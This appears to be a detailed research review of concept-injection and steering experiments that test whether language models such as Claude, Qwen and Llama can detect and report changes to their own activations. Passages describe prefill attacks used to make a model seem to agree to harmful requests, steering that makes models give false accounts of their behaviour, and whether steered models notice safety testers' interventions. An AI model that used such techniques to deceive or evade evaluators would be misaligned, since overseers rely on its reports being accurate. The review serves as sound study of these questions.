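| Report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Binder and colleagues | Lindsey |
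|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers its temperature from its own text | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The model predicts its answer to a hypothetical question | Unclear | Unclear | Accept | Reject |
| The model completes "I am thinking about" with the injected word | Accept | Probably accept | Accept | Reject |
| The model correctly reports an injection before mentioning the concept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept, if it represents its own state |

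Song and colleagues cite the self-prediction result as evidence of privileged access. But an outsider could get the answer by running the model on the hypothetical question, using about the same amount of computation, so the result seems not to meet their own definition. Lindsey calls such predictions self-modelling because they concern what a model would do rather than the state it is in.

The completed sentence about love is the most important example for steering. The model's answer contains information about the injected vector that an outsider couldn't get from the conversation alone. But steering can make a model mention a concept without the model noticing it, so privileged access alone doesn't show that the model noticed the concept.

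### Steering a tendency and asking about it

Researchers have injected a concept into a model and asked the model about it. They have also used steering to give a model a tendency and then asked the model to describe it.

Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking, even though the training examples never mention risk-seeking. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA to train the model to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option in various scenarios, without labelling which was which. They then examined what LoRA's additions to the weights contributed to the activations. These contributions pointed along nearly the same line for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the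 Battle of Trafalgar, which means that fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector.

Wang and colleagues then kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector on the same choices. They added it at one layer, only at the last token before the answer. The steered model identified itself as risky or safe at least as accurately as the fine-tuned one.

Lindsey takes this as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes partly from introspection. A simpler explanation is that a vector carrying a general idea of caution can make both cautious choices and the word "cautious" more likely. When Wang and colleagues checked which tokens the direction from safe fine-tuning promoted most, they found "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet". If so, the model's description is accurate and depends on the vector, but the model has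 not examined its own tendency, just as it can say "love" without examining its state.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector produced this behaviour almost perfectly, but the steered model was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had such a trigger. LoRA failed in the same way, so the problem was not specific to steering.

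Kocielnik and colleagues studied the link between behaviour and self-report much more thoroughly, in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking with two games, in which the player flips cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and loses by going too far. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks. They made steering vectors in nine ways and recorded which had a clear effect. The table counts combinations of a method, a model and a game or questionnaire.

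| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Steering vectors derived from instructions appeared to change both the model's behaviour and what it reported about itself. But one of the instructions was to "flip as many cards as possible", which encourages large numbers as well as risk-taking. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues from the instruction vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

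They then mixed a vector B that changes behaviour with a vector S that changes self-report:

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either 1 or −1. Suppose B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5. With s = 1, the result is (0.71, 0.71), which makes the model act more riskily and describe itself as more of a risk-taker. With s = −1, the result is (0.71, −0.71), and the model still acts more riskily but describes itself as more cautious. Depending on the model, 69 to 89% of the mixtures with s = −1 moved behaviour and self-report in opposite directions, as intended.

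These results seem to conflict with those from Gemma, where a vector trained on choices did change the self-report. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. A vector trained on many scenarios has to capture a general notion of risk, while a vector from one game can rely on features of that game. The vectors from the models' own choices kept just 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tried them on the other game. Their experiment covers single decisions by fairly small models, so it leaves open how closely self-report and behaviour are linked in larger models or longer tasks. It does show that a researcher can't infer a change in behaviour from a change in what a steered model says about itself.

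### Steering deception features and asking about experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features related to deception and role-play. They first told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After it responded, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer as honestly as possible. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four randomly chosen features together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of 50 trials with them amplified.

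Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of having experiences were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They also tested the same steering on TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and they conclude that the features may control honesty in general.

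The TruthfulQA result is weaker support than it looks. It compares two steered conditions, so the gap between them could come largely from amplification making the model less accurate. In addition, TruthfulQA measures whether answers are correct, not whether the model is honest.

Another explanation for the claims is that suppressing the features weakens a trained habit of denial. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured how often 115 models deny being conscious and attributes the denials to training. Berg and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that the steered model made no claims of experience after control prompts, which had it write about Roman history, generate ideas about consciousness, or answer without any preparation. They also found that the same steering had little effect on whether the model produced violent, sexual or other content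 that training discourages.

These checks make a general breakdown of the model's training unlikely. They don't rule out a narrower effect, in which the prompt about focus invites a description of inner experience and suppressing the features removes the usual disclaimer. Berg and colleagues accept that suppression may partly undo the model's training to deny experience, and that settling the question would require experiments on base models. They add that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, and that suppressing role-play features would not stop such imitation.

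A more basic problem is that the steering changes how the model reports but does not set the state it reports on. Suppressing the features might allow Llama to say that it has experiences, if it does, or lead it to repeat what human writers say about themselves, if it doesn't. Either could produce a rate of 96%, so the figure cannot show whether Llama has experiences. Even a model that sincerely reports its beliefs could have picked up a false belief about itself from its training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes the same objection in causal terms, arguing that such steering shows that a report depends on the representation that leads to it, but not that it depends on the state it describes.

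In concept-injection experiments, the researcher decides which trials contain a vector, and so can mark each of the model's answers right or wrong and calculate true and false positive rates. No one can calculate these rates for claims of experience, because that would require trials in which experience is known to be present and trials in which it is known to be absent.

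## Anthropic's concept injection experiments on Claude

Lindsey used concept injection to test whether Claude's statements about its internal state depend on that state. Conversation alone can't settle this, because models can imitate the introspective language they learned from human writing. The results, first published online in October 2025, cover nine Claude models that Anthropic had released to customers, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, all now several generations old.

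### How the test works

To make a vector for "dust", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about dust" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. He did the same for 100 other words, averaged those activations, and subtracted the average from the activation for "dust". The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. At that token the model is about to write about dust, so the vector may also encode an intention to talk about it. He made 50 vectors this way, from words such as "bread", "secrecy" and "volcanoes".

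In the prompt, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a one-word agreement that Lindsey wrote for the model, the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Steering starts after the explanation, at the blank line before this question, and continues through every token of the answer. Lindsey tried steering strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread across the network's depth, with 50 trials for each combination.

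Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the right word or something close to it. An answer that reported the thought only after naming the word failed.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The order matters because the model had already written the word when it reported the thought, so anyone reading the answer could have reached the same conclusion.

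*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how detection works. It cites an argument that detection is the strongest existing test of whether a model does more than put the injected concept into words, because a vector for dust, for example, has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

The judge's instructions were slightly looser than Lindsey's stated rule. They allowed the model to report the thought "along with" the word, and listed being "drawn to the idea of" the word as an acceptable answer. That answer is close to "I am thinking about love", which Lindsey does not count as introspective awareness. In the successful answers he prints for "constellations", "poetry" and "algorithms", the model does report a detection first, but he doesn't state how many of the scored successes did so.

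### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey opens with examples he selected. He made one vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When he injected it, Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. His trials with the 50 single-word vectors measure how often the model gives reports like this.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lucky guessing can't explain the 20% success rate, because a model that answered "yes" at random would also have to guess the right word.

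The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. The 20% success rate is a rough estimate, because ten successes in 50 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many settings tends to overstate a result. But Lindsey also used the same layer and strength 2 on new lists of 50 famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, and Opus 4.1 had some success with every list. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

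### Failures at low and high strength

At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing. The vector may have been too weak, but the model also missed some concepts at strengths where it noticed others. At high strengths, the model wrote about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text.

| Injected word | From the answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dust, strength 2 | "there's a distinct sense of 'dust' that feels artificially prominent" | Success |
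| Ocean | "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." | Denial, though the word appears |
| Dust, high strength | "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" | Treats the dust as real |
| Vegetables, high strength | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | Ignores the question |

The ocean answer shows that steering can change what a model writes while the model denies that anything has happened. Lindsey counts this as a failure, but says the model may have detected the injection internally and that something, such as a trained impulse to refuse, may have kept it from reporting this.

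### Testing other explanations

To control for a general push toward answering "yes", Lindsey used 20 unrelated questions. Half were about facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired.

Injection did not make the model say "yes" to these questions more often. That result is useful but not conclusive, because a push toward "yes" changes the answer less often when "yes" was very unlikely to begin with. Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of "yes" by 25. A 1% chance rises to about 20%, but a one-in-a-million chance rises to only one in 40,000, and the experimenter sees no change. Opus 4.1 never said "yes" in the clean trials, but 100 trials are too few to distinguish these two starting probabilities.

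Another of Lindsey's tests shows that injection can raise the rate of "yes" answers when "yes" is already fairly likely. He asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. The model showed signs of recognising the concept in only 2 of the 50 injected trials. In one, where the word was "amphitheaters", it described "grand concert halls". The model may have noticed a disturbance that it couldn't name, or the vectors may have made "yes" more likely when the answer was undecided.

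Safety testers don't tell a model that they are steering it, so this question, asked without explanation, is closer to their situation. Based on these figures, Opus 4.1 would rarely have named what a tester had injected, though it is less clear whether it would have suspected something.

Lindsey also considered that injecting a concept such as "dust" might make the model more likely to talk about dust, and that it might claim to detect a thought because this gives it an opening to do so. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust either way. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the main result.

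Random vectors had a much weaker effect. The model reported no injections until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length that worked for concepts. Even then, it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, although it didn't have to name anything to succeed. The vector's direction therefore matters as well as its length, which is evidence that the model isn't just detecting any large disturbance.

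The injected direction doesn't have to stand for a recognisable concept. Lindsey reversed his concept vectors and found that, at strength 4, they worked about as well as the originals. The reversed vectors had no obvious meaning, because he had made each original by comparing a single word with the average of many. The words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, though it may have been right that something was there. This fits the objection that a model may react to an unusual state without recognising a thought.

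### Differences between Claude models

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the highest scores, which Lindsey takes as a sign that introspective awareness may grow with general ability. The evidence for this trend is thin because the two best models are closely related, and among the other seven, more capable models didn't do consistently better. The models also differ in many ways besides ability.

The models also differ in how willing they are to do introspective exercises. Some older Claude models were reluctant, and the judge's instructions treated an answer that denied having thoughts as a failure. A low score could therefore reflect what post-training taught a model to say about itself. Lindsey therefore tested "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same base models but have post-training designed to avoid refusals. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported an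 injected thought significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Other helpful-only models often reported thoughts on trials without an injection. The helpful-only Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant".

The base models Lindsey tested had fairly high false positive rates, and none named injected concepts more often than it gave false positives. He concludes that post-training is key to bringing out the ability to detect injected concepts. Post-training evidently trained the released models not to report injected thoughts when there were none. It's less clear whether it also improved detection or only revealed an existing ability, because a base model that answers "yes" most of the time can't show what it detects.

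Lindsey also asked the models "What are you thinking about?" while steering them at every token. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models. He gives this result less weight because steering could produce it just by making a model more likely to mention the word.

### An injected word and a sentence on the page

A vector for "bread" comes from the model's activations in response to that word, so injecting it might make the model behave as if "bread" were part of the text. To test this, Lindsey showed the model an unrelated sentence, such as one about a clock ticking loudly, and injected the vector only at that sentence's tokens. In one run, he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In another, with the same injection, he asked it to repeat the sentence.

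To score the answer to the question about thoughts, the judge chose the most closely related word from a list of ten that included the injected word, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The copied sentence had to match the original exactly. At medium injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both tasks. It did best with injections at the same layer as before, about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 got both answers right for the same sentence and word more often than the other models, but every model did much better than chance.

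The model's answer of "bread" is weak evidence of awareness here, but comparing the two runs is more informative. Injecting the same vector at the same tokens changed the model's answer to one question but left its copy of the sentence intact, so the model did not simply mistake the injected word for text.

Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising. Copying may rely on attention in the early layers, which still hold the original words because the injection happens later. Answering the question about thoughts may instead draw on the later layers. He also warns that the result depends on the wording, since the Opus models did much worse when he removed the instruction "Answer immediately".

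### Claiming a word that someone else wrote

The prefill experiment does not involve asking the model about injections. Prefilling an answer means writing the beginning or all of it for the model. Attackers do this to make a model appear to have agreed to a harmful request, hoping it will continue. A model that can tell its own words from inserted ones is harder to fool this way.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. He then asked whether the answer was intentional or an accident. Models typically called it an accident, which was correct in that they hadn't chosen the word.

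He then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. When it claimed to have meant the word, it invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case it called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but Lindsey still counted the response as a claim of intent.

Lindsey ran several controls to narrow down the cause. He injected the vector of a random other word to check that the injected concept had to match the prefilled one. When he compared models, he measured the drop in apologies against either this condition or no injection, whichever had fewer apologies. He also checked that the model could still copy the sentence, to rule out that the injection had simply overwritten the text. Finally, he moved the injection to the question that follows the prefilled word.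 If the vector merely made the model more likely to defend "bread", it should have worked there too, but it had no similar effect, so the result depended on the state of the activations before the word appeared.

Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against what it had planned to say. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because he added the vector while the model was reading the sentence, not when it was about to answer. The injection may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. If the model then worked out again which word the sentence suggests, it would find "bread" plausible without consulting any earlier plan. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could draw on anything between the raw text and a finished intention. Even on the weaker reading, the experiment shows that the model judges whether a word was its own partly from its earlier activations, not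 just from the visible text.

In this experiment, Opus 4.1 responded most to injections slightly past the halfway point of the network. Injecting at the layer two thirds of the way through, which had worked best in both earlier experiments, had no effect. Lindsey concludes that Claude has no single mechanism for introspection and uses different ones for different questions. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 again showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones.

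The steered model's answer also fails Lindsey's accuracy requirement. The answer depends on the model's internal state, but it is false because Lindsey chose the word. If a model uses its activations to decide what it meant to say, anyone who can change those activations can make it give a false account of its own behaviour.

### Thinking about a word on request

In Lindsey's last experiment, which involves no injection, he told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched that word's vector. The match was closer when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but in most models it was above the level for unrelated words in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as a direct instruction. Models can therefore adjust what they represent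 while writing something else, but Lindsey notes that this may not require introspective awareness.

### A later test on Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adapted the injected-thought test to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their vectors from a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The tool averages this effect over a thousand texts, so the direction doesn't depend on any particular context.

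The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and they wrote the beginning of its answer, including the claim that it had detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely word for the thought was "elephant", which was also one of the most common false alarms from the helpful-only Opus 4. When the researchers added the vector for another concept, such as "lightning", the model named that concept in most trials.

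The experimenters supplied the claim that Claude had detected an injection, so this result concerns only whether Claude could name the injected concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, leaves out this step, which makes it seem as if Claude had noticed the injection unaided. The experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 detects injections more often than Opus 4.1 did.

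The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows more about how a model finds the word for an injected concept. Lindsey's main test added the vector to every token of the answer, where it could push the model directly toward the concept. Gurnee and colleagues added theirs only to the user's message. The model said "lightning" when the question required it to name the thought, and the injection did not make it say the word before that point.

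Gurnee and colleagues then made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each one into a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same length and injected them separately. The lens part made the model name the concept nearly as often as a pure lens vector did, while the remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength.

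This follows partly from the method, since the lens picks out directions that make a word more likely. But it also means most of a vector made by Lindsey's recipe contributes little to naming the concept. That part might still help the model notice that something is unusual, but the experiment can't show this because the model's answer already contained the "yes".

### Invented details and claims about experience

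When Claude correctly detects an injected thought and names the concept, it also adds other details. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper and described the thought as artificially placed. With the vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", it claimed to have emotional reactions. Lindsey can check only the detection and the concept's name, because all he knows is that he added a vector and which concept it came from. The other details may be made up, which a prompt about injected thoughts and minds encourages.

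Claude did invent such details in the prefill experiment, when it gave reasons for choosing a word it hadn't chosen. People can make the same mistake. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites research on choice blindness, in which people who receive something other than what they picked often explain why they preferred it. A made-up explanation therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks all access to its own state, but it is a reason not to accept a report's details just because its main claim is correct.

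Lindsey lists further limits. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment. Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversations. A vector may also represent something in the model besides the word it came from.

He also advises against strong conclusions about consciousness. Some philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Lindsey writes that his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness but don't directly address subjective experience. Their relevance also depends on the theory of consciousness. Some theories require a mind to represent its own states, so evidence of such representations would matter a great deal. Others require a biological body or brain, which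 would make a language model's ability to report an injected word irrelevant.

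## Repeating the experiments in open models: noticing without naming

Only Anthropic can change Claude's activations, so other researchers have repeated Lindsey's test on open-weight models. Three of these studies separately examine abilities that his success score combined or left out: noticing an injection, naming the concept, and judging the injection's strength. Their findings conflict on how much a model can detect beyond the fact that something has changed.

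### Noticing an injection and guessing "apple"

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) gave Lindsey's prompt to two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 plus 771 common nouns. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen, using 15 layers and 5 strengths, and 26,272 on Llama, using 8 layers and 4 strengths.

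Without steering, neither model ever reported an injection. At steering strengths 5 and 6, Qwen reported an injection in about 30 to 60% of its answers, depending on the layer. These rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers, so the share of all trials was lower.

The models were much worse at naming the concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even without steering, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Llama gives it 0.01%, so the same bias can't explain Llama's guesses.

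Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of detection content-agnostic. In their view, the model detects that something is unusual but not which concept is involved, so it guesses a common, concrete word. When it does name the right concept, it does so because the vector makes that word more likely as the model writes.

Two further tests on Qwen support this view. In the first, the researchers stopped steering once the prompt ended, so the vector no longer acted on the answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially after injections in the middle and late layers.

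In the second, they measured how many words Qwen took to name a concept. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones took about 15 words when the concept was injected 20% of the way through the network, and about 43 words when it was injected 35% of the way through. Qwen could therefore report an injection and guess wrongly sooner than it could name the right concept. They also ran each combination of concept, layer and strength four times, and Qwen was right all four times in only 9 of 6,568 cases. A model that could read the concept from its own state should have been more consistent.

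Another of their arguments is weaker. They expected a model with partial access to the concept to make wrong guesses related to it, and found no such relation. But they had told the AI judge to accept anything in the "same semantic neighborhood", such as "weather" for "lightning", so related guesses could not appear among the wrong ones. The lenient marking does make the low naming rates more convincing.

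### Inferring an injection from odd-looking text

A steered model might be able to detect an injection without any access to its internal state. If steering makes it expect text about blood, an ordinary conversation that never mentions blood will look odd, and the model could infer that someone has interfered with it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to people who conclude that they are drunk because the room is spinning.

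To test this, they steered a model and showed it a conversation between a researcher and a fictional model, whose only reply was "Ok." They asked the steered model whether the fictional model had an injected thought. If odd-looking text explains detection, the steered model should say "yes" about the fictional model as often as about itself.

Qwen often answered "yes" about the other model, although it had no evidence of an injection there. But for injections about a quarter of the way through the network, Qwen reported its own injections up to 51 percentage points more often than the other model's. Llama's largest gap was 15 points. For injections about 65 to 75% of the way through, Qwen's rate of "yes" answers about the other model rose steeply and, at the highest strengths, exceeded its rate for itself.

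Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap at early layers as evidence that models have direct access to their internal states. They later lost confidence in this conclusion because the prompt about the other model was also longer. When they gave Qwen a similarly long prompt about itself, its detection rate at early layers fell to about the rate for the other model. A short prompt about another model produced many more "yes" answers than the long one, though often still fewer than the short prompt about Qwen itself. So much of the original gap came from prompt length.

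Another experiment replaced the reply "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, such as "Blood." Unsteered Qwen then answered in 58% of trials that the other model had an injected thought, which is a reasonable inference from such a strange reply. Steering Qwen toward the same concept lowered this to as little as 34%, so steering made the word seem more normal. When the question was about Qwen itself, the strange reply made detection more frequent. If Qwen were inferring the injection from odd-looking text, detection should have become less frequent, because steering toward blood makes the word "blood" seem less odd.

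Steering can also make a model more likely to agree with strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald kept the prompt format but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Unsteered Qwen always answered "no", while steered Qwen answered "yes" in 12 to 16% of trials at the layer with the strongest effect. This is well below its detection rate, but it suggests that some apparent detections are just agreement. Lindsey's unrelated questions would not reveal this, because they are not about injected thoughts.

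In smaller models, a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the scores Llama 3.1 8B gives to "yes" and "no" before choosing a word. Injection favoured "yes" as much for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as for the question about an injected thought. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar shift in open models for questions such as whether the Earth is flat.

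### Asking after the steering has stopped

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a model during one part of a conversation and asked it about the steering later. They added a concept vector while the model processed the user's first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before the model processed the question. The vector's effects remained in the key-value cache, where software stores the results of attention calculations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. The model's attention could still draw on this altered cache when it processed the question.

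The researchers wrote all of the text, including the opening of the final answer, "The answer is", and kept it the same with and without the injection. They then measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The model could not infer the injection from anything it had written under steering, and the vector could not act directly on the answer.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. With a plain prompt based on Lindsey's, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier states reaches later tokens and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

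Injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by roughly 1.5 under the plain prompt and by about 80 with the document, so the document did more than make the model likelier to say "yes" in general. Filler text of the same length and documents on other subjects helped much less with this prompt.

Answers to clear factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that invite common mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts by more than the answer to the question about injection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the shift. Part of the shift may still be a general effect on questions the model is unsure about.

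### How much the wording matters

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, combining four ways of describing the intervention with one of five documents or none. They measured accuracy by averaging the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one. A model scores 50% if the injection doesn't change its answers.

The best prompt for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included a passage of meaningless Latin. This prompt scored 84%, compared with 70% for the accurate description with the explanatory document. But a model can answer the vaguer question correctly if the injected concept is prominent, without noticing that anyone put it there. The steered model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" is a similar case.

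Another prompt falsely told the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. The model did about as well with this description as with the accurate one, so a correct "yes" doesn't show that it knew what kind of change they had made.

The same wording had very different effects on other models:

| Accurate description of the injection | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
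| Without a document | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
| With the explanatory document | 69.6% | 88.6% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" on only about 73% of trials with one, so the injection made a "yes" less likely. One possible reason for the false positives is that the prompt stated that a concept "has been injected" even on trials without an injection, and the document may have made Llama more inclined to believe this.

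Testing with a single prompt can therefore miss a model's ability to detect an injection, even when another prompt would reveal it. Choosing the best of many prompts can instead overstate that ability, particularly when the best prompt asks an easier question.

### Which of nine concepts?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so a vector that merely made the word "love" more likely would not produce the right number.

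They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and two bits among four. Correctly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time gives log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits, while answers unrelated to the injection give zero.

The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. This is as informative as narrowing nine options to about three, although the model did better on some concepts than others. With this prompt, it gave the right number a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never identified "cats" or "bread".

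The 1.66 bits came from the most favourable of 24 prompts, which used poetic language about concepts "echoing" and included a text on the history of human introspection. When the prompt described the injection accurately, the result was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. Even with that document, the model was biased towards certain answers. It gave "programming" an average probability of 43% across all nine injected concepts, perhaps because its developers trained it to write code.

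These answers still contain information about the injected concept, which a content-agnostic signal could not provide on its own. But the model may have compared the listed concepts with traces of the vector in the cache, without recognising that anyone had injected it. Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that the model represents its own state as such.

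### A signal that fades before the output

The model's final answers may also understate what its activations contain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined the activations with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. They had injected the vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but "yes" began to gain probability only around layer 48. It approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected also peaked at layers 61 and 62, and the figures in bits come from those layers rather than from the final output.

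Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without steering, but later layers reversed this. On unrelated questions, steering mostly favoured "no", so the rise did not come from a general push toward "yes".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but didn't test them. Post-training may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, the training text may make such claims unlikely, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The lens doesn't show that the model had concluded "yes" and then hidden it, because a middle-layer reading captures an unfinished calculation.

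Other work confirms that information in a model's activations need not reach its answer. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used over 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models, with up to 15 billion parameters, to compare their reports after real interventions and after sham ones that changed nothing. The reports ranked a real intervention above a sham one 50.07% of the time, where chance is 50%. In two of the models, linear probes detected interventions from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after a real intervention.

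*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models report injected pain states. Its main experiments added the pain vector while a model worked on a task, but not while it later wrote its report. The models did not report the pain states.

### Judging how strong an injection is

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected ten concepts at four layers and three strengths, with two kinds of vector and two choices of which tokens to steer, for a total of 480 trials per task. In the strength task, they told the model that they had injected a thought and asked whether it was weak, moderate, strong or very strong. The prompt gave a numerical range for each category.

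| Task | Guessing | All settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and name the concept, with Lindsey's prompt | 0% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Decide whether there was an injection | 50% | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Classify the strength | 25% | 18.3% | 70.0% |

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model can judge an injection's strength much better than its content. The 70% result doesn't support this, because every trial in the best setting had a strength of 9, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 100%. Over all settings, the model did worse than guessing and worse than the 33% it could have scored by always answering "moderate", since the three strengths were equally common.

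They also report that detection and naming drop sharply when the wording changes. The low scores may be partly due to the procedure, which allowed answers of up to 100 tokens with Lindsey's prompt but only 20 in the other tasks. A model that began by explaining its reasoning could reach the limit before it answered. The best score with Lindsey's prompt was 20%, but the average over all settings was only 3.3%.

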